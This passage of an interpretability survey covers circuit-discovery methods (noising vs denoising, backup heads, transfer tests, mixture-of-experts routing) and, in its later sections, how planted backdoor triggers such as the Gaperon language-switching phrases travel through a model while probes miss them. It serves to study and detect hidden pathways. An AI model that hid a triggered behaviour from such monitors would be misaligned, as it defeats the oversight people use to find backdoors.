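$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is what denoising measures, namely how much the component's original value raises the score when everything around it comes from the altered prompt. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is what noising measures, or how much the score falls when the component loses its original value while its surroundings keep theirs. The interaction (INT) is the difference between them, so

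$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$$

A positive INT means that the original surroundings amplify the component's effect, and a negative INT means that they reduce it. In a transformer, part of the signal always bypasses the component through the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Later layers combine this part nonlinearly with the component's output.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each altered prompt kept the template but used three unrelated names. For L9H9, a Name Mover Head (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero), the averages were:

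| Rest of the model runs on | Score with the head's altered value | Score with its original value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompt | $Y(a')$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | PIE = 2.575 |
| Original prompt | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a)$ | NIE = 0.294 |

The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. Restoring L9H9's original output on the altered prompt (denoising) has a large effect because no other head is writing "Mary" there. Replacing that output on the original prompt (noising) has only about a ninth of the effect, because other heads write "Mary" too.

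### How the interaction changes the rankings

Circuit studies usually rank components by noising, so the interaction affects which components they keep. These six heads show how much the two rankings can differ.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L9H0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
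| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L9H6 copies the right name, but noising makes it look like one of the most harmful heads in the model. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers fall from ranks 4–12 by PIE to ranks 15–128 by NIE.

Ranking by PIE instead would miss a different group. Induction heads such as L5H5 help the model detect that a name has occurred twice. Restoring that signal in the altered prompt does not help, because Mary and John are not in it and the Name Movers have no correct name to copy. Of nine heads that help detect the repetition, only L5H5 ranks in the top 26 (the size of the published circuit) by PIE, while all nine do by NIE.

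The two rankings had a correlation of 0.509 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

The effect of some heads changes sign when others are absent, so calling such a head harmful or helpful requires saying what else is active. In the intact model, ablating L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25, so the head is harmful. When the Name Movers are removed, it helps, with an NIE of +0.27. The NIE of L11H2, one of the eight backups, goes from −0.36 to +0.24.

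The effect of a whole group of components can also depend on the rest of the model. Ablating the 118 heads outside the published circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has been removed. A faithfulness test measures only the effect with the circuit intact.

However, a negative INT does not identify backups. Three of the four heads that resemble Name Movers have a negative INT, yet their effect hardly changes when the Name Movers are ablated. L10H2 has an INT close to zero, but its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 under the same ablation. INT measures a head's interaction with everything else at once, so finding the particular component it interacts with requires an experiment on both.

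### Why similar prompts hide the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction depends on how much the two prompts differ inside the model:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it. The average curvature of the later layers, $\bar{H}$, describes how much one change alters the effect of the other. If the later layers only add their inputs, both the curvature and INT are zero.

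Suppose the score is $m \times b$, where $m$ comes from the component and $b$ from its surroundings. If both go from 1 to 3, INT is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4. If both go only from 1 to 2, INT is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter.

Experiments in GPT-2 Small fit this. The NIE and PIE rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in a grammar task where the altered prompt changed one word from singular to plural, and 0.919 on IOI when the altered prompt only swapped the two names.

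The two measures agree when the prompts are similar, but a component's effect still depends on the rest of the model. With swapped names, L5H5 drops out of the top 26 because both prompts contain a repeated name, so repetition detection barely varies between them. Like any patching score, INT misses the effect of a trigger that neither prompt contains.

Many test models lack this problem. Researchers often test discovery methods on small transformers whose correct circuit is known because a program called Tracr compiled them from known code. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patch can therefore interact with the rest of the model only if some operation combines the patched variable with another that also changed. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was essentially zero for every component and pair of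 inputs. A method that performs well on these models has barely been tested on the kind of interactions found in GPT-2.

### Dormant or always active

It is not settled whether backups really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are active all along. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied this signal gradually, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1), and measured what later units contributed. A unit that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

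$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 units. It was negative for 52 of those, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. In their account, a counterweight normally opposes the signal, and ablation just removes that signal. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test were also counterweights.

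The evidence covers one main task at one token position, and the relationship stops being linear once the signal goes beyond the opposite answer's value. But Gong and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion, since the backups already contributed 0.57 before the Name Movers were ablated.

This difference matters when looking for hidden pathways, because an always-active counterweight leaves some trace in the unmodified model, while a fully dormant backup may leave none. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can be identical to those of an irrelevant component. In that case, no score built from those measurements could distinguish the backup from the irrelevant component.

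### The cost of searching over sets

Testing every combination of components would find every such dependence, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads alone form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in total. Its 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs. Each combination must be run separately on each prompt. Testing only pairs would miss a behaviour with three interchangeable causes, because the third still produces it when any two are removed.

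Interaction scores narrow the search. Measuring NIE and PIE for all 144 heads takes 290 runs per pair of prompts (two ordinary runs, plus two patched runs for each head). A large gap between a head's NIE and PIE means that its importance depends on the rest of the model. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also scored all 45 pairs among ten IOI heads. Three heads with almost no effect in single patching, including L9H9, contributed clearly in pairs.

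Gong and colleagues avoid testing every pair of components by ablating a known set, measuring every other component again, and ranking the components by how much their effects have grown. This takes about two runs per component per prompt and captures interactions of every order with the removed set. On IOI, the method scored 0.941 at ranking the documented backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other trios of heads did similar damage but gave a score of about 0.40, so the result depends on knowing which heads to remove. The method was also much weaker on a broader set of mechanisms, where the average rank correlation with independently measured repair was 0.12.

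Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, changes many components at once and works backwards. If an intervention changes heads 2 and 5 by amounts $a_2$ and $a_5$, the response is approximately

$$y = a_2x_2 + a_5x_5 + a_2a_5x_{2,5}$$

where $x_2$ and $x_5$ are the separate effects and $x_{2,5}$ is the interaction. One response cannot reveal all three unknowns, but many different combinations can. If only a few effects are large, this takes far fewer runs than testing every pair. On IOI, the interaction between Name Movers and Negative Name Movers improved predictions most among the three that Erramilli tested. In Qwen-2.5-7B, separate effects alone explained 98.3 percent of the variation in a measure of refusal, and adding pairs brought no detectable improvement. Large interactions are therefore not inevitable.

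Both methods average over prompts, so dilution would hide an interaction that exists on only a few of them.

### Other components and other inputs

A component's effect depends on other components if changing them alters that effect on the same prompt. It depends on the input if it differs between prompts with no changes to the rest of the model. The two kinds of dependence often occur together, because the input determines the state of every component, but either can occur alone.

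Suppose a component adds 5 to the logit of a harmful answer on triggered prompts and nothing on others, whatever the rest of the model does. INT is zero for every pair of prompts because the component's contribution is added to the rest of the logit without interacting with it. A small INT is therefore not evidence against a rare pathway.

Conversely, if the Name Movers and their backups shared the work in the same way on every IOI sentence, INT would be large even though the model used a single mechanism throughout. A backup that acts only after a researcher removes three heads may never act in the unmodified model.

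INT shows that the same change in a component's output has different effects under two prompts. In the IOI experiments, though, one of those prompts was built so that the task had no right answer. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how two ordinary IOI sentences differ.

Measurements on individual inputs are better evidence. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair for the same head varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the effect it replaced. They also found that different neurons were responsible on different prompts. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) found that coefficients describing how attention heads interact in an image classifier changed sign between images.

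Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the spread of PIE across prompts exceeds its mean for 22 of the 26 circuit heads. For many of these heads, the mean is so close to zero that even a small spread exceeds it. The comparison is more informative for the Name Mover L10H0, which has a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of about 1.05, calculated from the published confidence interval. Even there, the spread could come from a single mechanism that affects some sentences more strongly than others.

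Interactions matter for rare pathways mainly because they let an input change what a familiar component does. In Khilar's backdoored model, the user's suggested answer decides the output only if "Quartz ledger:" comes first. Components that carry the suggestion could therefore have a large effect on triggered prompts and almost none on ordinary ones. Without a triggered prompt, a researcher could find this dependence only by reproducing the phrase's effect inside the model, which requires knowing or guessing what that effect is.

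## Whether models process similar inputs by different pathways

A hidden harmful pathway would be an extreme case of a model processing one input differently from similar ones. Milder cases among harmless prompts are easier to study and show how much variation an average circuit can conceal. Researchers routinely find different circuits for different prompts within a single task, but circuits that look very different can still perform the same function.

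### Tracing one prompt at a time

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, identifies what causes each attention head to attend where it does. ACC++ uses one ordinary run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so the result does not depend on which corrupted prompt is chosen for comparison.

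To set how much the token at position $d$ attends to the token at position $s$, a head computes a score from their residual stream vectors, $x_d$ and $x_s$:

$$\text{score} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_d)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

The matrix $\Omega$ comes from the head's weights. The sum on the right is its singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix as pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each pair with a strength $\sigma_k$. A pair raises the score when $x_d$ points along $u_k$ and $x_s$ points along $v_k$. The head then converts its scores for all positions into attention weights that add up to 1.

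Each residual stream vector is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score also splits into contributions from one component along one direction. For a given head and pair of tokens, ACC++ ranks these contributions by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that made the head attend from one token to the other. ACC++ starts with the heads that directly affect the answer, then repeats the procedure on the heads that sent them signals, working back through the model. Tracing stops at MLP layers because ACC++ does not identify what caused their signals.

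Franco and colleagues used 3,000 IOI sentences, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced those that the model answered correctly. They measured how many signals each pair of circuits shared and grouped similar circuits together. The three models gave three different patterns:

- In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, one for each name order. The wording made no clear difference.
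- In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order.
- In Gemma-2 2B, they formed no clean groups. The two name orders tended to separate, but several groups cut across both order and wording.

The split in GPT-2 Small comes partly from what reaches L9H9, a Name Mover Head. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name, Kelly. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". The signal also appears in computer code where a variable called "y" follows one called "x". The S-Inhibition Head L8H6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and L9H9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. This cannot work when the right name comes first, so L9H9 then relies on more general cues, such as whether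 a token repeats or mirrors an earlier one.

The same head therefore does the same job in response to different signals. The groups became more distinct as Franco and colleagues described the circuits in more detail, first by components, then by the connections between them, and finally by the signals on those connections. Researchers who only listed the important heads could easily conclude that GPT-2 Small uses one circuit for both name orders. A rare pathway could likewise run through heads that researchers already know well.

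Language had a similar effect in mGPT, a multilingual model. Circuits for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task grouped first by name order and then by language. They used largely the same components, but some signals were specific to one language.

These results are good evidence that the signals differ, but weaker evidence about what they mean. The automated labels distinguished a signal's strongest examples from random text for 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 Small and only 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The study also traced only correct answers, so it left out the errors that the published IOI circuit reproduces badly. Most importantly, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out, the study did not test whether the circuit for one group of prompts also works on other groups.

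### Moving a circuit to another version of the task

Rai and colleagues had already shown that one circuit can blend the mechanisms of two different tasks. They then used this kind of transfer test to study whether a single task can contain several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two people or three), the syntax (active or passive) or the subject matter (names or single letters). They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others of the same type.

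If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the circuits for variants $i$ and $j$, the loss from using the wrong one on variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f$ is faithfulness and $D_j$ is a set of 200 new prompts from variant $j$. The transfer failed if this loss was larger than the variation that Rai and colleagues would expect from the choice of test prompts alone. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants in both directions.

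| Task | Both directions work | Only one works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, because neither circuit can replace the other. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret. One variant's mechanism might include everything the other needs plus something extra, or the two might be distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

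Some of the one-way losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entity-binding circuit found using questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions got further apart. A researcher who tested this circuit only on questions about the first object could miss how poorly it explains questions about the eighth, even though both involve the same task.

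The totals make the problem look more general than it is. Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, and many of these compare positions in the same list, so they are not independent evidence. A loss also counts as a failure whenever it exceeds the noise, even if the circuit still explains most of the behaviour. The noise estimate accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit.

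### Circuits that differ without a difference in function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports the opposite result for a different kind of variation. It uses a copying task in which the model receives random words such as "A B C D", then ten unrelated words, then "A B C" again, and must output "D". The rule is always the same, but the words can be common or rare. The study sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. In each of five models, it then extracted three circuits for each band and three for a mixture of bands, for a total of 75.

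The extraction method, ACDC, goes through the connections one by one and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. The circuits it produced looked specialised. Circuits for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap between two circuits from different bands averaged only 0.37, on a scale from 0 (no shared connections) to 1 (identical connections).

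To test whether these differences mattered, the study took the core of edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. Edges that did something specific to rare words would help mainly on those words. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97 percent of the benefit carried over to the other bands. An equal number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010. In the other models, 81 to 96 percent of the benefit carried over.

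Most of the apparently specialised edges were artefacts of the extraction, an effect the study calls phantom specialisation. Between 87 and 93 percent of them appeared in only one of the three extractions for their band. ACDC is a greedy search, so a tiny difference between datasets can change which of several interchangeable connections it keeps.

Another experiment copied the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt into another prompt, without using the extracted circuits. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94 percent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. The model settled on its answer in a later layer for rare words, but this delay did not come with a separate circuit.

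One-way transfer between circuits may not mean that their mechanisms differ. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 percent accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the common bands were only 71.7 percent accurate on the rarer ones. The study attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the others. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same share of the model's edges, so size alone cannot explain their one-way pairs. But a harder variant might need more edges than an easier one even if the mechanism is the same, and a circuit found from the easier variant would then lack some of the edges the harder one needs.

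### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

How researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Suppose an attention head has 50 outgoing connections and circuit discovery selected two of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps those two and replaces the signal on the other 48. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50, because the head is the source of at least one selected connection.

Source-level evaluation can make a very incomplete circuit look accurate. For the core of edges common to all conditions, it gave accuracies 22 to 85 percentage points higher than edge-level evaluation did, with the largest gap in Pythia-1.4B. A source-level transfer test could therefore succeed because of connections outside the circuit, and miss a difference between two mechanisms. All the transfer results above use edge-level evaluation.

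### A check with two planted rules

Finding no difference is informative only if the test would have detected a real one, so the study trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A single token at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last word and copy the word that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts could differ only in that first token and have different right answers.

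Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads in the last three layers broke the copying rule but not the memorised one, and disabling the MLPs there did the reverse. This established, before anyone looked for circuits, that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The same procedure then detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The opening token works much like a trigger, so the experiment shows that circuit discovery and transfer tests can reveal a triggered mechanism when researchers know the trigger and have many prompts containing it. It does not show that these methods would find one in a large pretrained model, where mechanisms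 may be less cleanly separated.

The transfer test also cannot rule out a very small specialised contribution. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. The study found advantages of 0.016 to 0.029 under resample ablation. These disappeared under zero ablation, but that method also left the three largest models near chance, so any advantage in those models would have been hard to see.

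The accuracy is again an average, so it can hide a rare pathway. If 1 percent of the prompts in a band used a separate mechanism and the other bands' circuits failed on all of them, accuracy would fall by at most 0.01, which is too small to detect. Comparing individual answers makes large groups of such prompts less likely. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on a prompt in 78 to 93 percent of cases, and pairs from different bands matched slightly more often than pairs from the same band.

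In the study's second task, models chose "is" or "are" to match a common or rare noun. Circuits again transferred well between frequency bands. They had a reliable advantage on their own band in only one of the five models, where the advantage was 0.019.

### Two circuits for the same prompts

A search can also find different circuits for the same prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small while penalising any edge that an earlier search had used. On IOI, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. Chen, Jin and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

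They conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task and that all of them are active in normal operation. The experiments support the narrower claim that many small sets of edges can do the task alone. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's edges in place, but accuracy fell to 46 percent, about what guessing would give. If the second circuit were a working alternative inside the full model, removing the first should have done little harm.

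The smallest circuit has three edges and chooses the right name 86.7 percent of the time. The edges carry the input through the first MLP layer and then through a single attention head to the output. That head, L10H7, is a Negative Name Mover, which works against the right answer in the intact model. A plausible explanation is that, with most of its inputs set to zero, the head spreads its attention evenly and suppresses every name it sees. John occurs twice and Mary once, so the head would suppress John more, leaving Mary as the output. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99 percent, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent.

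Chen, Jin and colleagues could not find a good circuit for the whole IOI dataset that used none of those three edges, but they found one for each name order when they treated the two orders as separate tasks. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 Small uses different signals for the two orders.

### Transfer as the test of a distinct mechanism

Overlap between circuits turns out to be a poor guide to whether a model uses the same mechanism.

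| Circuits compared | Edge overlap | Does each circuit work on the other's prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Two IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small | 0.04 | Yes, they share the same prompts |
| Two planted rules in small transformers | 0.21 | No |
| Common and rare words in Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | Largely, though less well from common to rare |
| First and eighth objects in Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | Not from first to eighth |

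The Qwen circuits overlap more with each other than the Pythia circuits do, but they transfer far worse. Across Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions. Overlap therefore can't be used to tell one-way from two-way transfer.

The studies largely agree when judged by transfer. Only some changes to a prompt lead the model to use a different mechanism. Sequence completion is almost the same as the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, and all nine of Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways. Changing how common the words are, or removing the unrelated words between the two sequences, does not seem to change the copying mechanism. Changing which object a question asks about can change the mechanism considerably,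 even though a person might consider it a smaller change.

Transfer tests can still indicate a difference where none exists or miss a real one. A circuit may fail on new prompts because discovery left out part of a mechanism that both sets of prompts use. It may also succeed despite a real difference, since ACDC keeps or deletes each edge for the whole prompt, and two mechanisms might use the same edge at different words. Two mechanisms could also send different signals along the same edge. The circuits for GPT-2 Small's two name orders could therefore pass an edge-level test even if L9H9 responded to quite different information in each, so Franco and colleagues' groups remain a hypothesis about two mechanisms.

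The attention heads that matter most for a task can also differ between models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated several types of attention head in three models with about a billion active parameters each. On IOI, the most important heads in Pythia 1B were those that attend to the previous token, while in OLMo 1B they were those that attend to the repeated name. The comparison needs some caution, because in Xu's test GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on only 57 percent of prompts, far below the 99.3 percent that earlier work reported. Still, researchers cannot assume that a wording change that is harmless in one model will be harmless in another.

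### Heads that are active on some kinds of text

Some model components are visibly active on some inputs and inactive on others. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token has useful information. Many heads then put nearly all their attention on the first token and copy very little from it. Researchers call that token an attention sink and the head dormant.

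*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) gave an early example from Llama 2-7B. Head 26 in layer 16 was dormant on samples from Wikipedia and active on samples of computer code from GitHub. A circuit study based on encyclopaedia articles could reasonably have left this head out, although it contributes to how the model processes code.

This pattern may be common, since Xu reports that heads that mainly attend to the first token make up 43 to 78 percent of all heads in models of about this size. Heads that look dormant on a sample may be dormant on all text, or they may respond to text that the sample does not contain. Attention to the first token does not prove that a head is irrelevant. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, such heads contributed substantially to copying, by about the same amount in every frequency band.

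### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have switching built into their design. In place of a single MLP, each such layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for every token. If $x$ is the token's vector, the layer's output is typically

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i$ is the output of expert $i$, $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers only the $k$ experts with the highest router scores. OLMoE, an open model, has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, which allows about 4.4 billion different selections in one layer.

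Mixture-of-experts models do send different tokens through different components, since an unselected expert contributes exactly zero. Recent measurements suggest that experts rarely have a clear subject, such as chemistry or French. If they did, a researcher could easily look for rare pathways by identifying the experts that ordinary text seldom uses and finding out what they do.

*RouterInterp* (2026) tests whether an expert covers a single coherent subject or a collection of narrow, unrelated ones. It examines how tokens from different parts of a large text collection, such as research papers and computer code, were distributed among experts. Most experts received tokens from each part at close to the overall rate or below it. This fits the second account, because an expert with many narrow specialities spread across all kinds of text would look like a generalist in such a count.

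*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains routing by the geometry of the model's internal vectors. A router is a linear map, so it gives similar scores to similar vectors and sends those tokens to similar experts. In five pretrained models, Wang and colleagues found that the routing patterns were hard for people to interpret. Deeper layers used nearly the same experts for unrelated inputs, especially in models trained to reason at length. The experts used for a prompt also did not predict which experts the model would use while writing its answer.

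Other studies find much clearer specialisation when they look at smaller units. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the neurons inside experts that mattered most for each subject. Samples of the same subject from different sources shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples of different subjects shared only 15 to 24 percent. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studied a model whose experts are so small that each writes along a single direction, much like a neuron. In that model, 86 percent of the experts that processed a given token changed when its context changed.

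The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) scores an expert both by the tokens the router sends to it and by the tokens its output makes more likely. An expert that receives every kind of text in average proportions scores zero on the first measure but could still have a specific effect on the output.

These results suggest that mixture-of-experts models process different subjects differently, but that much of the difference lies inside the experts. A log of which experts were active would reveal a trigger that sends tokens to an unusual set of experts, but could easily miss one that activates a few rarely used neurons in a constantly active expert. Like other averages, scores based on broad subjects can miss a narrow speciality because it barely affects an expert's total.

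### How many prompts researchers can explain individually

Tracing single prompts would avoid the problem of choosing groups, but the tracing often fails. The best-known method for this is Anthropic's attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* introduced in March 2025. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable component trained to give nearly the same outputs using learned features. It then graphs how the active features influence one another and the answer on one prompt.

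*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that these graphs gave Anthropic researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. A random sample of user requests, many of them long, might well give a lower figure.

One cause of failure was that the original graphs treated attention as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed the obvious fact that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

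Kamath and colleagues therefore split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two words, much as ACC++ splits it into pairs of directions. The relevant heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. They had to suppress it in 3 to 10 percent of the heads at once, probably because other heads compensate. They describe these examples as first attempts, so it is unclear how much the extension raises the share of prompts researchers can explain.

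The extended graphs also show that a model can use several mechanisms together on one prompt. If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", some heads attend to "Sue" both because it followed "Mary" earlier and because it belongs to an aunt's name. The two contributions are largely independent and add to the same attention score. A harmful pathway could similarly add its effect while the familiar components work as usual. A tracer that keeps only the strongest contributions might then explain most of the answer correctly but omit the harmful part.

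## What triggered pathways look like inside a model

A trigger changes a model's behaviour far more than reordering two names does. Researchers have traced what happens inside models whose triggers they knew. A trigger could work through components that the model uses for nothing else, or through components that also process ordinary prompts. It could also use ordinary components but pass its signal between them in a form that the usual tools do not detect.

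Suppose a trigger makes a model switch from English to French, and a researcher who doesn't know the trigger studies only clean prompts (those without it). Patching between ordinary English prompts would reveal nothing about the pathway in any of the three cases. The researcher could learn more by studying how the model normally writes French. The amount they could learn this way depends on the form of the pathway.

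| How the trigger works | Circuit for ordinary French output | Monitor that looks for signs of French, if the trigger later appears |
|---|---|---|
| Through its own components | Omits the pathway | Shows nothing until the output turns French |
| Through ordinary French components | Includes much of the pathway, but not what switches it on | Shows French inside the model |
| Through ordinary components, with the signal in an unfamiliar form | Includes only the end of the pathway | Shows English until the last layers |

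### Comparing real triggers with fake ones

The best-studied case is Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining text. Some English passages switch to French after three Latin words, and a different Latin phrase comes before German text. In the trained models, these phrases switch the output language up to 99 percent of the time.

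Lasnier and colleagues compared the real trigger phrases with fake Latin phrases of the same length, ten for each language. They ran English passages followed by a fake phrase, replaced one attention head's output with its average from runs with the real phrase, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. To find the heads that normally signal the output language, they removed the triggers and compared French or German passages with English ones.

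They then took the top ten heads from each experiment and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads on the two lists. If the lists share $X$ heads, the index is

$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. In the 8B model, which has 1,024 heads, they shared five for French and six for German, while two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 on average. Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, rely on many of the same heads, so these heads are not a by-product of planting the triggers.

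This is good evidence of reuse, but half of the French trigger's top heads in the 8B model are not on the list for ordinary French. The evidence that the trigger depends on the shared heads is also weaker for French, because ablating them made German continuations clearly less probable but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it.

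### The French trigger's route through the 8B model

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B. They scored the output by its logit difference, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. Replacing the trigger's token vectors with random noise returned the output to English. They then restored one component at a time to its value from the triggered run and calculated

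$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{noised}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{triggered}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{noised}}}$$

The logit difference was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a component that raises it from −0.9 to 3.1 recovers about 63 percent of the effect.

The model first assembles the trigger in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads gather information from the phrase's nine tokens into the last one. No single head recovered more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the ten strongest together recovered 20 to 25 percent. A circuit search that kept only heads with an effect of at least 5 percent would therefore drop every one of these heads, even if every prompt in its dataset contained the trigger.

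The heads seem to assemble each word separately and then combine the words in almost any order. Four of the five rearrangements of the three words still worked at least 96 percent of the time, and the fifth, full reversal, worked 70 percent of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries removed nearly all the effect.

In the middle layers, the signal persists but is hard to read. Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, at each layer to identify the language of a text from the model's internal state. The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, and as French only near the end. But corrupting the state at the last token in any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been present in the middle layers too.

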